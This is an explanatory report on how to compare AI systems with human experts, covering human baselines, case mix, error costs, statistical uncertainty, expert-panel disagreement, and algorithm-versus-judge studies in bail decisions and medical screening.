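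A more recent study, *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), had a stronger human baseline. It tested whether AI can build working AI agents for seven business jobs, such as reviewing invoices or handling airline bookings. Two people also attempted each task. They had about four hours and could use Claude Code, a programming assistant, with the model Claude Opus 4.8. The table compares their scores with the average score from three attempts by an agent that used the same model without human help.

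| Job | The two people | Their average | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing invoices | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Recording customer calls | 0.45, 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Checking documents against policy | 0.43, 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Making slides | 0.43, 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Handling airline bookings | 0.56, 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Answering questions about customer data | 0.51, 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
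| Supporting bank customers | 0.09, 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The agent beat the weaker person on four jobs, the average on three, and the stronger person on only one (slides). Someone could therefore write a headline that AI wins most of the time or almost never, depending on whether they compared it with the weaker or the stronger person.

Letting people use AI was sensible because few companies now have to choose between an AI agent and a programmer without AI. The useful question is what a person adds. People may help partly by asking better questions. They drew out 83% of the requirements that a simulated customer would reveal only if asked, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8. But two people per job are too few to represent programmers in general. The comparison also favors the agent because it used only the agent's successful builds, while the benchmark normally gives an unusable build a score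 of zero.

General claims that AI has reached "human level" also need a comparison group. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, propose a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They would then report the percentage of them that an AI system outperforms on each kind of mental ability. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, want to compare AI with the whole world's population. Nobody has tested that population, so they use a language model to estimate its performance from existing test results. They report that the best versions of this method made small errors on groups with known results, but the human baseline is still partly a language model's estimate. Neither baseline would help a hospital judge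 an AI system that reads X-rays, because most adults can't read them.

### Which cases?

Suppose an AI system gets 98% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones right, while a doctor gets 95% of easy cases and 75% of hard ones right. If 90% of the cases are easy, the AI is more accurate overall, at 94.2% compared with the doctor's 93%. If half are easy, the doctor is more accurate, at 85% compared with 79%. The ranking changes when about 83% of the cases are easy, so a clinic can't use a study to choose between them if the study doesn't report its mix of cases.

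Researchers often use whatever cases are easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues found that 27% of benchmarks relied on convenience samples for some of their questions. They give the example of a mathematics exam designed to be taken without a calculator. Its numbers are chosen to be easy to work with by hand, so a language model's score on it would not predict how the model handles larger numbers. In medicine and law, the cases with known outcomes can also be unrepresentative, because some outcomes are recorded only if the decision went a particular way.

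The share of cases that have the condition also matters, because it affects how often a positive finding is correct. *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reader who correctly classifies 90% of people with a disease and 90% of people without it. If half the people have the disease, 90% of the reader's positive findings are correct. If one person in 100 has it, only 8% are. In that case, among 1,000 people, the reader would find nine of the ten who are ill but also flag 99 of the 990 who are healthy.

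If researchers test AI on a set where half the patients are ill, and compare its share of correct findings with that of doctors in an ordinary clinic, the AI will seem far better than it is. The same skill produces a higher share of correct findings when more of the patients are ill. The simplest way to avoid this is to have the AI and the doctors judge the same cases, drawn at random from those the AI would be used on. If the condition is too rare for a random sample to contain enough examples, researchers can add more and then reweight the results.

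### What information, time and tools?

Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people and AI the same instructions, response format and tools. This is a good starting point, but identical conditions can still favor one side.

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics and child psychology. Competence is what someone or something knows, and performance is what they do when tested. For example, babies drop their toys, but probably because they have poor control of their hands, not because they don't know that things fall. In experiments, they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface, as if surprised.

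Firestone argues that comparisons with AI should make similar allowances, and describes three ways to do so:

- **Give the AI human limits.** Tiny changes to a picture can make an AI system mistake a cat for a dog, even though people see no difference. But a digital file contains details that are too fine for human eyes. When researchers made AI systems view pictures through a simulated retina, the changes needed to fool them also made the cat look like a dog to people who saw it only briefly.
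- **Give people the AI's limits.** An image classifier confidently labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", which seems bizarre until one learns that it had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from labels on the same list, they tended to agree with the classifier more often than chance would predict.
- **Give each side a suitable version of the task.** People can recognise an object from a small piece of a photograph until the piece shrinks past a certain size, when they suddenly fail. AI systems declined gradually on the same pieces, but researchers had chosen those pieces to suit people. On pieces chosen to suit the AI, its accuracy fell just as sharply.

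Some differences remain after these adjustments. Nine image-recognition networks did barely better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find easy. Differences in eyesight and limits on the allowed answers couldn't explain the gap, so Firestone considers it a real difference in ability.

A high score can also overstate an AI system's ability. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a system that classified skin cancers successfully from photographs, partly by checking for a ruler, which was less likely to appear in photographs of harmless growths. If a clinic photographed every patient's skin beside a ruler, the system could raise many false alarms.

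For a patient or an employer, performance on the job matters more than competence. A doctor's knowledge doesn't help a patient if the doctor is too tired to use it, so a comparison shouldn't test only well-rested doctors if the software would replace tired ones. Likewise, a correct diagnosis doesn't help if the software records it in a form the hospital's computers can't read. Competence matters for deciding what to do about a failure, because fixing a file format is easy but teaching a system something it doesn't know may be impossible. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks required structured answers, such as a particular file format, so researchers should report formatting failures separately from wrong answers.

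The information each side receives can change a result in the same way. Psychiatrists usually know a patient's history and can watch how the patient sits and speaks. A test that gives them only a few lines of text removes much of the information they use, but takes nothing away from a language model that works only with text. A test to decide which of the two to rely on should give the psychiatrist any extra information they would have in practice, even though this makes the conditions unequal. A study of whether the two interpret text equally well should give both only the text.

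The choice of tools can reverse a ranking even between AI models. When Srivastava and colleagues ran every model with the same basic software, GPT-5.5 scored 12% and a rival model, Kimi K3, scored 31%. GPT-5.5 scored 33% with Codex, OpenAI's programming software for its own models. Codex was also allowed to use more computing, so the improvement may not come from better design alone. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system that people will use, including its tools and instructions. Testing the model alone could underestimate how well the product works.

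### How many attempts?

Software can repeat a task many times without tiring, as *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out, whereas people slow down and lose concentration. Researchers therefore tend to collect many answers from an AI system and only one from each person. How they combine the AI's answers can determine the result of the comparison.

Suppose a programmer completes a task 80% of the time and an agent completes it 60% of the time, with each attempt independent. If researchers count the agent as successful when at least one of five attempts works, it scores 99% and beats the programmer's single attempt. If they use its average success rate, it loses by 20 points. If they require all five attempts to work, it scores 8%.

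Counting the AI's best attempt is reasonable if an automatic test can identify it, but the human programmer should then get the same test and the chance to try again. Otherwise, the comparison should use the AI's average result, because that is what a user who asks once can expect.

A single run can also be misleading. In Srivastava and colleagues' invoice task, the agent's three builds averaged 0.72 ± 0.38, while both people scored 0.99. The agent might have seemed as good as the people to someone who saw only its best build, or useless to someone who saw only its worst.

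When testing people, researchers should usually recruit more participants rather than collect more attempts from the same person. They should also give each person the cases in a different random order. If everyone judges the hardest cases last, when they are tired, researchers can't separate the effects of difficulty and fatigue.

### How bad is each error?

Suppose a doctor and an AI system read the same 1,000 scans, 50 of which show a tumour. Each makes 50 errors, so both are 95% accurate. The doctor misses 10 tumours and raises 40 false alarms, while the AI misses 25 and raises 25 false alarms. The table gives the total harm under different assumptions about the relative seriousness of the two types of error, with the less serious one counting as one unit.

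| | Doctor | AI system | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| A miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm | 140 | 275 | Doctor |
| Both errors are equally bad | 50 | 50 | Neither |
| A false alarm is twice as bad as a miss | 90 | 75 | AI system |

The first row is more realistic for a fast-growing cancer, since a false alarm may lead only to another scan. The last row could apply if a false alarm leads to surgery and the tumour is a type that grows so slowly that most patients would never notice it.

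When two decision-makers are equally accurate, the one with fewer misses is better whenever a miss is worse than a false alarm. When their accuracy differs, the ranking changes at a different point:

break-even ratio = extra false alarms / misses avoided

If the AI raised only 15 false alarms, its accuracy would be 96%, higher than the doctor's. The doctor would still have 15 fewer misses but 25 more false alarms, so the break-even ratio would be 25/15, or about 1.7. Anyone who thinks a miss is more than 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm should prefer the less accurate doctor. Publishing the number of each kind of error lets readers apply their own ratio.

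Before the test, researchers should agree on how many false alarms are as bad as one missed tumour, and tell both the doctors and the AI's developers. Otherwise a doctor may read scans cautiously because a missed tumour could harm a patient, while the developers have set the AI to make as few errors as possible. Their results would then differ partly because they had different aims. If the AI gives each scan a score, its developers can change the cutoff to suit the agreed ratio, but they should choose it using other scans, because a cutoff chosen on the test scans makes the AI look better than it will be in use.

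### How certain is the result?

Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Without them, readers can't tell a real difference from chance.

Suppose an AI system gets 84 of 100 cases right and a doctor gets 80 right. If they judged different cases, the 95% confidence interval for the AI's lead runs from about −7 to +15 percentage points. If they judged the same 100 cases, and exactly one of them was right on 12 of those cases (the AI on eight, the doctor on four), the interval narrows to about −3 to +11, because both faced the same easy and hard cases. It still includes a small lead for the doctor. If both judged the same 1,000 cases with the same pattern of results, the interval would run from about 2 to 6 points, which is good evidence that the AI is more accurate than this doctor.

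Comparing AI with a single doctor can mislead, because another doctor might do much better. When Elangovan and colleagues compared three radiologists with Google's Gemini 3 on chest X-rays, the radiologists found 68% of enlarged hearts on average, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points between them. Gemini found 78%, so it may have found more than one radiologist did and fewer than another did. Learning how Gemini compares with radiologists in general would require testing more radiologists, not just adding more X-rays.

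A small study that finds no significant difference does not show that AI and people are equally good. In the example with 100 shared cases, the AI might be 11 points better. Researchers who want to show that the two are equivalent should say in advance how large a difference would matter, then test enough cases and people to rule out a difference that large.

### When the reference answer is an opinion

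Often, unlike in the examples so far, nobody knows the right answer, so researchers use the majority opinion of a panel of experts. Elangovan and colleagues argue that this can make weak and strong performers look alike.

Suppose each expert on a panel has a 60% chance of siding with the majority on any case. An equally trained expert outside the panel would also match the majority about 60% of the time. If 100 cases are treated like 100 tosses of a weighted coin, that expert has roughly a one in 60,000 chance of scoring at least 80. If experts side with the majority 90% of the time, the chance is 99%. An expert's low score may therefore reflect disagreement on the panel rather than a lack of skill.

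Someone who guesses at random on yes-or-no cases will match the majority about 50% of the time, however much the experts agree. If experts match the majority 90% of the time, an expert's expected lead over the guesser is 40 points, but if they match it 60% of the time, the lead is only 10 points. With a lead that small, an expert could easily score lower than the guesser on a small test.

To see whether this happens in practice, the team used 500 chest X-rays from Stanford. Five radiologists had independently recorded whether each image showed various conditions, and the majority opinion became the reference answer. Three other radiologists provided the human baseline. The team compared them with three AI models using F1, a score from 0 to 1:

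F1 = 2 × correct findings / (2 × correct findings + false alarms + misses)

Unlike accuracy, F1 gives no credit for recognising that a healthy patient is healthy. The table shows the results for an enlarged heart.

| Agreement on the panel | X-rays | Share with an enlarged heart | Radiologists' F1 | Gemini 3's F1 | Gap in F1 | Gap in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 142 | 51% | 0.64 | 0.67 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
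| 4 of 5 | 196 | 37% | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 5 of 5 | 162 | 4% | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| All X-rays | 500 | 30% | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Elangovan and colleagues conclude that the overall score hides a large difference in skill between Gemini and the radiologists. The gap is only 0.02 overall, but 0.35 where the panel was unanimous.

That gap depends heavily on the mix of cases, however. The unanimous group contains only about six enlarged hearts. Judging from its published scores, Gemini found four of them and raised 13 false alarms among the other 156 X-rays. With so few enlarged hearts, those false alarms lower its F1 sharply. If half of the X-rays had shown an enlarged heart and both sides had kept the same rates of misses and false alarms, Gemini's F1 would have been about 0.76 and the radiologists' about 0.87, a gap of 0.11. The accuracy figures also show a smaller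 difference, which was already visible in the overall results. The radiologists seem to be better, but the 0.35 gap overstates their advantage.

The results for medical devices visible on the X-rays are stronger evidence for the team's argument. The panel was unanimous on 345 images, 46% of which showed a device, so there were plenty of images both with and without one. The radiologists were right on 98% of these 345 images and Gemini on 72%. On the 50 images that split the panel three to two, the radiologists were right on 67% and Gemini on 62%. A study made up mostly of disputed images would have shown a much smaller gap than the one on the unanimous images.

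Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of expert agreement, especially if the overall score is below 80%. Researchers should also state how many experts judged each case, how many cases are at each level and how many of those are positive. The enlarged-heart results show why the last two counts are necessary.

This is a useful remedy, but agreement among a few experts is a rough measure. If five people tossed coins instead of looking at the X-rays, at least three would always agree, and all five would agree on one image in 16. On average, 69% of them would agree with the majority. Larger panels give a better idea of which cases are in dispute.

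A panel of experts also can't detect errors that all its members share. Suppose an early tumour is so faint that no radiologist would notice it. The panel will unanimously call the scan clear, and if an AI system finds the tumour, its finding will be counted as a false alarm. Unanimous errors would be rare if the experts' errors were independent, but the experts have read the same textbooks and are looking at the same image. Only later evidence, such as a biopsy result or another scan, can show that the AI was right. Where such evidence exists, researchers should use it instead of expert opinion.

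Leaving out the disputed cases would also be a mistake. Disagreement about the right answer makes them a poor test of whether AI or doctors are better, but they still matter to patients and may be the cases where doctors most need help.

The people in the baseline must also be different from those on the panel that sets the reference. In a second analysis, of about 200,000 mammograms, Elangovan and colleagues had no independent reader, so they took the "human" answers from the same doctors whose opinions set the reference. Where those doctors agreed, the human score was a perfect 1.00 because the analysis compared their answers with those same answers.

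### When experts have different standards

Experts can disagree about what a good answer is, even when they agree on the facts. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI models' answers to invented messages about mental health. After practising together with the scoring guide for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists rated each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy and the likelihood of harm.

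The three psychiatrists agreed poorly on all eight. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, where 1 is perfect agreement. Their ratings differed more on dangerous subjects, such as suicide, self-harm and hallucinations, than on attention deficit disorder. This is worrying, although the differences between subjects were small. On average, a rating on suicide was 0.60 points from the median of the three scores, compared with 0.46 for attention deficit disorder.

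Raters agreed least on whether the AI made its limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague gave a 4. According to interviews, they differed because the stricter psychiatrist gave high marks only if the AI explicitly reminded users that it was not a professional, while the colleague was satisfied if it didn't claim to offer therapy and suggested getting professional help.

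If one psychiatrist gives a score of 2 and another gives a 4, the average is 3, which neither believes is right. In Stanford University's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing*, Jafari says that more experts wouldn't help, whether there were three or 1,000. The researchers polled over 100 psychiatrists at a conference and found them almost evenly split. A larger panel would at least show how common each view is, but it couldn't show which is correct, because the disagreement is about values.

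Jafari and colleagues argue that better measurement can't resolve such disagreements, but that seems too pessimistic for the question about limits. If the scoring guide had specified whether an explicit reminder was required, all three psychiatrists could presumably have checked for one. They might still disagree about whether the requirement was a good idea, but a company or regulator could decide that openly instead of leaving it to whichever experts it hired.

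When no one can settle the standard in advance, researchers can measure how closely the AI agrees with each expert and compare that with how closely the experts agree with one another. If the AI agrees with each psychiatrist about as often as the psychiatrists agree with one another, its judgments fall within the normal range of professional opinion, though they may still be wrong. Stanford University also reports the team's suggestion that cases should get more human attention when experts disagree about them.

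### A checklist

Two reporting standards cover many of these points. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers who test AI for chemical and biological dangers to describe how they recruited the people in a human baseline and how the human test differed from the AI's. Developers who tested no people should explain why. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) adds that evaluators should define what counts as a correct answer, explain why the reference answers are valid and check whether the AI could have seen those answers before.

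Anyone reading or planning a comparison can ask:

1. What decision will the result inform, and who would otherwise make it?
2. How many people took part, how did the researchers choose them, and how much did their scores vary?
3. Do the cases resemble those the AI will meet in use, including the share that are hard or rare?
4. Did each side have the information, time and tools it would have in practice?
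5. Does the AI's score come from one attempt, an average or its best attempt, and did people get the same chance?
6. How many misses and false alarms did each side make, and how much worse is one than the other?
7. How large is the uncertainty, and does it allow for differences between people as well as between cases?
8. Are the reference answers facts or opinions? If they are opinions, how often did the experts agree, and were they different people from those in the baseline?

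## How can decisions be compared when outcomes are known for only some of them?

Simple formulas often predict what people will do as well as or better than experts. Psychologists established this using cases where they knew what each person went on to do. In many real decisions, that information is missing. When a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether the defendant would have returned to court, so nobody can check directly whether an algorithm would have chosen better. Economists have partly overcome this problem by comparing strict judges with lenient ones. They found that algorithms did better than most judges, but not the best ones.

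### Formulas and experts

The psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical and statistical prediction in a 1954 book. In the clinical method, an expert weighs the facts of a case informally, sometimes after discussing it with colleagues. In the statistical or "mechanical" method, someone puts the facts into an equation or a fixed procedure, such as adding a point for each past conviction. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) compared the accuracy of the two methods across 136 studies and found that the mechanical method was almost always equal or superior. No more than 5% of the studies favoured the expert, according to Pollock's later *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

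"Equal or superior" includes ties, so these figures show that formulas rarely do worse, but not that they usually do much better. One advantage of a formula is that it gives the same fact the same weight every time, which the federal judges studied by Clancy and colleagues did not do.

Grove and Meehl attributed the few cases where experts beat the formula to chance and to the experts having more information. Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg can make a better prediction, but it is hard to distinguish such a decisive fact from one that only seems important.

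### Untrained people against court software

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) compared its predictions with those of 400 people recruited online, who presumably had no expertise in criminal justice. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each one would reoffend within two years. The descriptions gave seven facts, including age, sex and criminal history, but did not mention race.

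The experiment covered 1,000 defendants, so each one received about 20 predictions. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that the pooled predictions were right 67% of the time and COMPAS 65.2%, a difference small enough to be chance. The crowd and COMPAS agreed on only 69.2% of the defendants. These figures imply that the crowd alone was right about 163 defendants and COMPAS alone about 145, so the predictions for about 308 defendants depended on which method a court used.

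Pooling 20 predictions removes much of their noise, but a defendant usually faces one judge. Individual participants were right about 62% of the time.

Dressel and Farid also found that a formula using two facts was nearly as accurate as COMPAS, which they described as using 137. Equivant, the company that makes COMPAS, replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 describe a defendant's needs and aren't used in the risk score. This corrects the description of the tool but doesn't explain why it did no better than a crowd of amateurs.

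Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the design had helped the amateurs by telling them after every prediction whether they were right, which judges rarely find out. They ran new experiments with 645 people and gave this feedback to only some of them. They also added tasks, such as predicting arrests for violent crime, which are much rarer. The table shows the accuracy of each method.

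| | Arrest for any crime (48% of defendants) | Arrest for a violent crime (11%) |
|---|---|---|
| People without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| People with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| The researchers' own formula | 68% | 89% |

People without feedback predicted far too many arrests for violent crime, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare such arrests were. Feedback corrected much of this error. But someone who predicted that no defendant would commit a violent crime would also have been right 89% of the time, so the accuracy figures don't show that COMPAS can identify violent people.

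A better test is whether a method ranks people correctly by risk. Lin and colleagues tried this with people on probation, 9% of whom later went back to prison. They gave some participants a fuller description of each person, including employment and drug use. The half these participants considered riskiest contained 58% of those who returned to prison, compared with about 50% for a random half. The riskiest half according to the LSI-R, another risk tool, contained 74%, and the half chosen by the researchers' formula contained 80%. With only a few facts, participants ranked people about as well as the formula did, but the extra facts improved the formula's ranking and barely helped participants.

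The amateurs therefore matched the software only when they had a short list of useful facts. When the outcome was rare, they also needed regular feedback. Judges have more training than the amateurs, but they get less feedback and see more irrelevant detail.

### The people who stay in jail

The researchers in these experiments knew what every defendant had later done. A court that wants to compare its judges with an algorithm can't know this, because the judges' decisions determine whose behaviour it can observe. This is usually called the selective labels problem, a name that *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) credits to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. A label is the recorded outcome an algorithm learns from. Banks have the same problem, since they never learn whether the applicants they turned down would have repaid a loan.

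In the US, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, and may demand money (bail) as a condition of release. Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and 140 of them fail to return to court, a failure rate of 20%. An algorithm would also release 700. It would choose 500 of the same people, 70 of whom failed, and 200 people whom the judge jailed. Its failure rate depends on what those 200 would have done:

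| How many of the 200 would have failed | Algorithm's total failures | Algorithm's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 10% |
| 30 | 100 | 14% |
| 70 | 140 | 20% |
| All 200 | 270 | 39% |

The judge's 20% failure rate falls within the algorithm's possible range of 10% to 39%, so we can't tell from the records which is better. Of the 200 people whom only the judge would release, 70 (35%) failed, so the algorithm is better if fewer than 35% of the 200 people whom only it would release would have failed.

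An analyst might assume that those 200 would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. If 15% of the similar defendants failed, the algorithm's failure rate would be about 14%, easily beating the judge's. But the judge may have jailed the 200 for a reason that isn't in the records, such as a remark about leaving the country. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that every method of filling in missing outcomes depends on assumptions that nobody can verify.

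### Strict and lenient judges

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, reduced the need for such assumptions by using the differences between judges. They trained and tested an algorithm on the records of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The central comparison works as follows, again with invented numbers:

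1. **Find judges with similar cases.** As in TRAC's sentencing data, near-random assignment gives lenient and strict judges similar defendants.
2. **Start with the people whom the lenient judge released.** Suppose this judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants and 176 of them fail. The court knows what all 800 did.
3. **Let the algorithm jail the riskiest of them.** It picks 100 of the 800. If 50 of those had failed, the remaining 700 include 126 failures, a rate of 18%.
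4. **Compare the result with the strict judge's.** The strict judge also released 700 of 1,000 similar defendants, and 140 of them failed, a rate of 20%.

The algorithm's failure rate is two percentage points lower, and this comparison doesn't require guessing how jailed people would have behaved. The number of releases must be equal, because anyone can lower the failure rate by jailing more people.

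The lenient judge's records also show how some of the people jailed by the strict judge would behave if released. The lenient judge released 100 more people and had 36 more failures. Assuming that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, about 36% of the extra people failed. Behaviour is then unknown for 200 people in every 1,000, instead of 300.

This method has two limits. The lenient judge had already jailed 200 people, perhaps for good reasons that weren't in the algorithm's data, so the 18% is partly due to the judge's decisions. The comparison also doesn't cover defendants whom even lenient judges jail.

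Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, the risk New York judges were supposed to consider. For the strict judge in the example, a 24.7% reduction would mean about 35 fewer missed appearances among the 700 people released. The figure for jailing is less certain than the step-by-step comparison because it depends partly on an estimate of what many of the people jailed by judges would have done if released.

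### Could the judges have good reasons?

The University of Chicago Crime Lab (2024) gives two reasons why a judge's departure from an algorithm's prediction isn't necessarily a mistake. A defendant's behavior in court may lead the judge to jail someone who looks safe on paper, and the judge may have aims that the algorithm doesn't account for.

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, responds to these objections by testing judges one at a time. Kleinberg and colleagues pooled the judges' decisions. According to a 2022 version of Rambachan's paper, their conclusions about judges therefore require all judges to have the same preferences and equally good private information, and to apply the same standard to every kind of defendant. These are strong assumptions, since a judge might be strict because they are good at spotting defendants who will flee.

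Rambachan shows that a judge's decisions can prove that the judge predicts badly only under some assumptions. No set of decisions can prove this if the judge may care about any fact in a defendant's file for its own sake, or if jailed defendants might have done anything if released. But if some facts, such as past missed court dates, matter to the judge only as signs of risk, and there are limits on what jailed defendants might have done, then some decisions can show that the judge predicts badly.

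Suppose a lenient judge releases 95 of 100 defendants with short criminal records, and ten fail. Even if all 100 had been released, at most 15 would have failed. A strict judge sees 100 similar defendants and releases 60. Five of the possible 15 failures are among those released, so at most ten of the 40 jailed defendants, or 25%, would have failed. Suppose the strict judge also releases some defendants who have often missed court, and 40% of them fail. The judge has then released a riskier group than the one jailed. Private information about the defendants can't justify this, because a judge who used it well would have jailed the riskier people instead.

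After allowing for chance, Rambachan found errors of this kind in at least 20% of New York City judges. These judges responded too little to the difference between very safe and very risky defendants. The true share could be much higher, because the test detects only mistakes that no private information could explain. The test could also count mercy as a mistake if a judge deliberately favours a group whose membership the analysis treats as relevant only to risk.

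The 2022 version also simulated replacing the judges who made these errors with an algorithm. Rambachan scored each policy by a weighted mix of missed court dates and jailing, and assumed the worst about the missing outcomes. Using the algorithm only for the very safe and very risky defendants never did worse than the judges and could improve the score by up to 20%, but using it for everyone could worsen the score by up to 25%, depending on how much weight jailing received. These results are a good argument for automating the clearest cases first.

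Judges may also care more about violence than about missed court dates, or may want to avoid racial disparities. Kleinberg and colleagues reported that their algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. This answers those two concerns, but judges may have others. For example, a judge might release a risky defendant because they are the only carer for a small child, and measures of crime would not include that benefit.

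Arrests also measure crime imperfectly. Police don't learn of many crimes, and they watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others, so an algorithm trained on arrests partly learns where police are watching. Missed court dates are a more reliable measure because the court records them itself.

Newer statistical methods still require assumptions. When judges see information that the records omit, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can give only a range for some results. To get a single figure, it assumes that among defendants with identical records, the judge's release decisions are unrelated to how the defendants would behave, and that every kind of defendant has some chance of release. The first assumption rules out the courtroom knowledge that judges say they rely on.

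### Judges who overrule the algorithm

Many courts give judges a risk score and let them overrule it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested whether judges improve on the score when they overrule it. They studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic US and a version of its risk tool used from 2016 to early 2020. Judges there saw a recommendation and two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. By law, they could consider only these two risks, which weakens the objection that they were pursuing other aims.

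The team compared each judge's failure rate with the rate the algorithm would have had if it released the same share of defendants. A judge who overrules the algorithm only because they generally prefer to release more people will do exactly as well as the algorithm on this measure. A judge does better or worse only by disagreeing with the algorithm about which defendants are risky.

Angelova and colleagues also used differences in leniency to fill in the missing outcomes, which they needed to estimate the algorithm's failure rate. Suppose that among defendants with low scores, 10% fail when judges release 80% of them and 11% fail when judges release 90%. Extending that trend in a straight line suggests that 12% would fail if a court released them all. The relationship might not be linear, so the team also tried curves and a version that stopped at the most lenient judge and allowed a range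 for the remaining defendants. The results were similar. Without using leniency, the team could conclude only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

They used it to estimate that 90% of the judges did worse. On average, the judges' decisions raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of judges would have done at least as well by choosing at random which recommendations to overrule. The 90% figure is compatible with Rambachan's 20%, which is a minimum estimated for another city under weaker assumptions.

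The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overruled it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar in the records, so the difference must come from what they learned outside the records. The team tested this by building a formula to imitate each group's decisions from the recorded facts alone. The skilled judges did better than the formula that imitated them, which suggests that their private information was useful, while the less skilled judges did worse than theirs, so their private information mostly added noise.

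Some of that noise came from judges' reactions to earlier cases. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, less skilled judges jailed more low-risk defendants, but failure rates did not detectably improve. In a survey, these judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while skilled judges put more on mental health, drug use and money. The skilled judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

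However, these judges had all seen an algorithm's score and recommendation. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared cases in which bail judges received a recommendation with cases in which they didn't. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. One explanation is that judges risk less blame if they can point to a recommendation when a defendant they released commits a crime. The Angelova study therefore shows how well judges correct an algorithm, and judges who had never seen its scores might have done better or worse.

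Judges may also use the same kind of information differently for different people. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes an experiment in which judges read about imaginary defendants, with or without an estimate of their risk. Adding the estimate reduced the chance of a prison sentence from 59.5% to 44.4% for affluent defendants, but raised it from 45.8% to 61.2% for poorer ones. So even an accurate algorithm can lead to unequal decisions.

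Courts could let only the skilled judges overrule the algorithm, but they would first have to identify them. Age, politics and years of experience don't help, because the skilled judges resembled their colleagues in all three. Lin and colleagues suggest that judges could write down their own estimate of each defendant's risk and later receive a report on what happened. These reports would show which judges predict well among the people they release, and might help the others improve, but they would not cover the people the judges sent to jail.

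## Does AI make fewer errors than doctors?

The answer depends on the task. In breast screening, radiologists who use AI find more cancers than radiologists who don't, with about the same number of false alarms. Language models now often diagnose better than doctors when both work from the same written description of a patient. On difficult scans, the best models are nearly as accurate as specialists, but their confidence is a less reliable sign of when they are wrong than specialists' confidence is.

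The reliability of AI and humans is easier to compare in medicine than in the courts. Doctors often discover a missed illness later because the patient gets worse, whereas nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Hospitals can also randomly choose which patients to assess with AI.

A randomised trial in ordinary care gives the best evidence of what happens when a hospital adopts AI. But trials take years, so the software is often old by the time the results appear. Most trials also test doctors working with AI rather than AI alone. Researchers can compare AI directly with doctors much faster by using old scans or written cases. These comparisons show which does better with the same information, but not how either would do with a patient in the room. A small set of very hard cases can test the limits of a system's ability and whether it recognises those limits, but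 can't measure its error rate in everyday use.

### How breast screening works

Most countries with breast screening programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists separately examine each mammogram (a breast X-ray). *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) describes the German system. If either radiologist sees something suspicious, they discuss the case with a senior colleague. If the suspicion remains, the clinic recalls the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound. The 12 German sites in the study recalled about 42 women in every 1,000, and six had cancer, so most recalls were false alarms.

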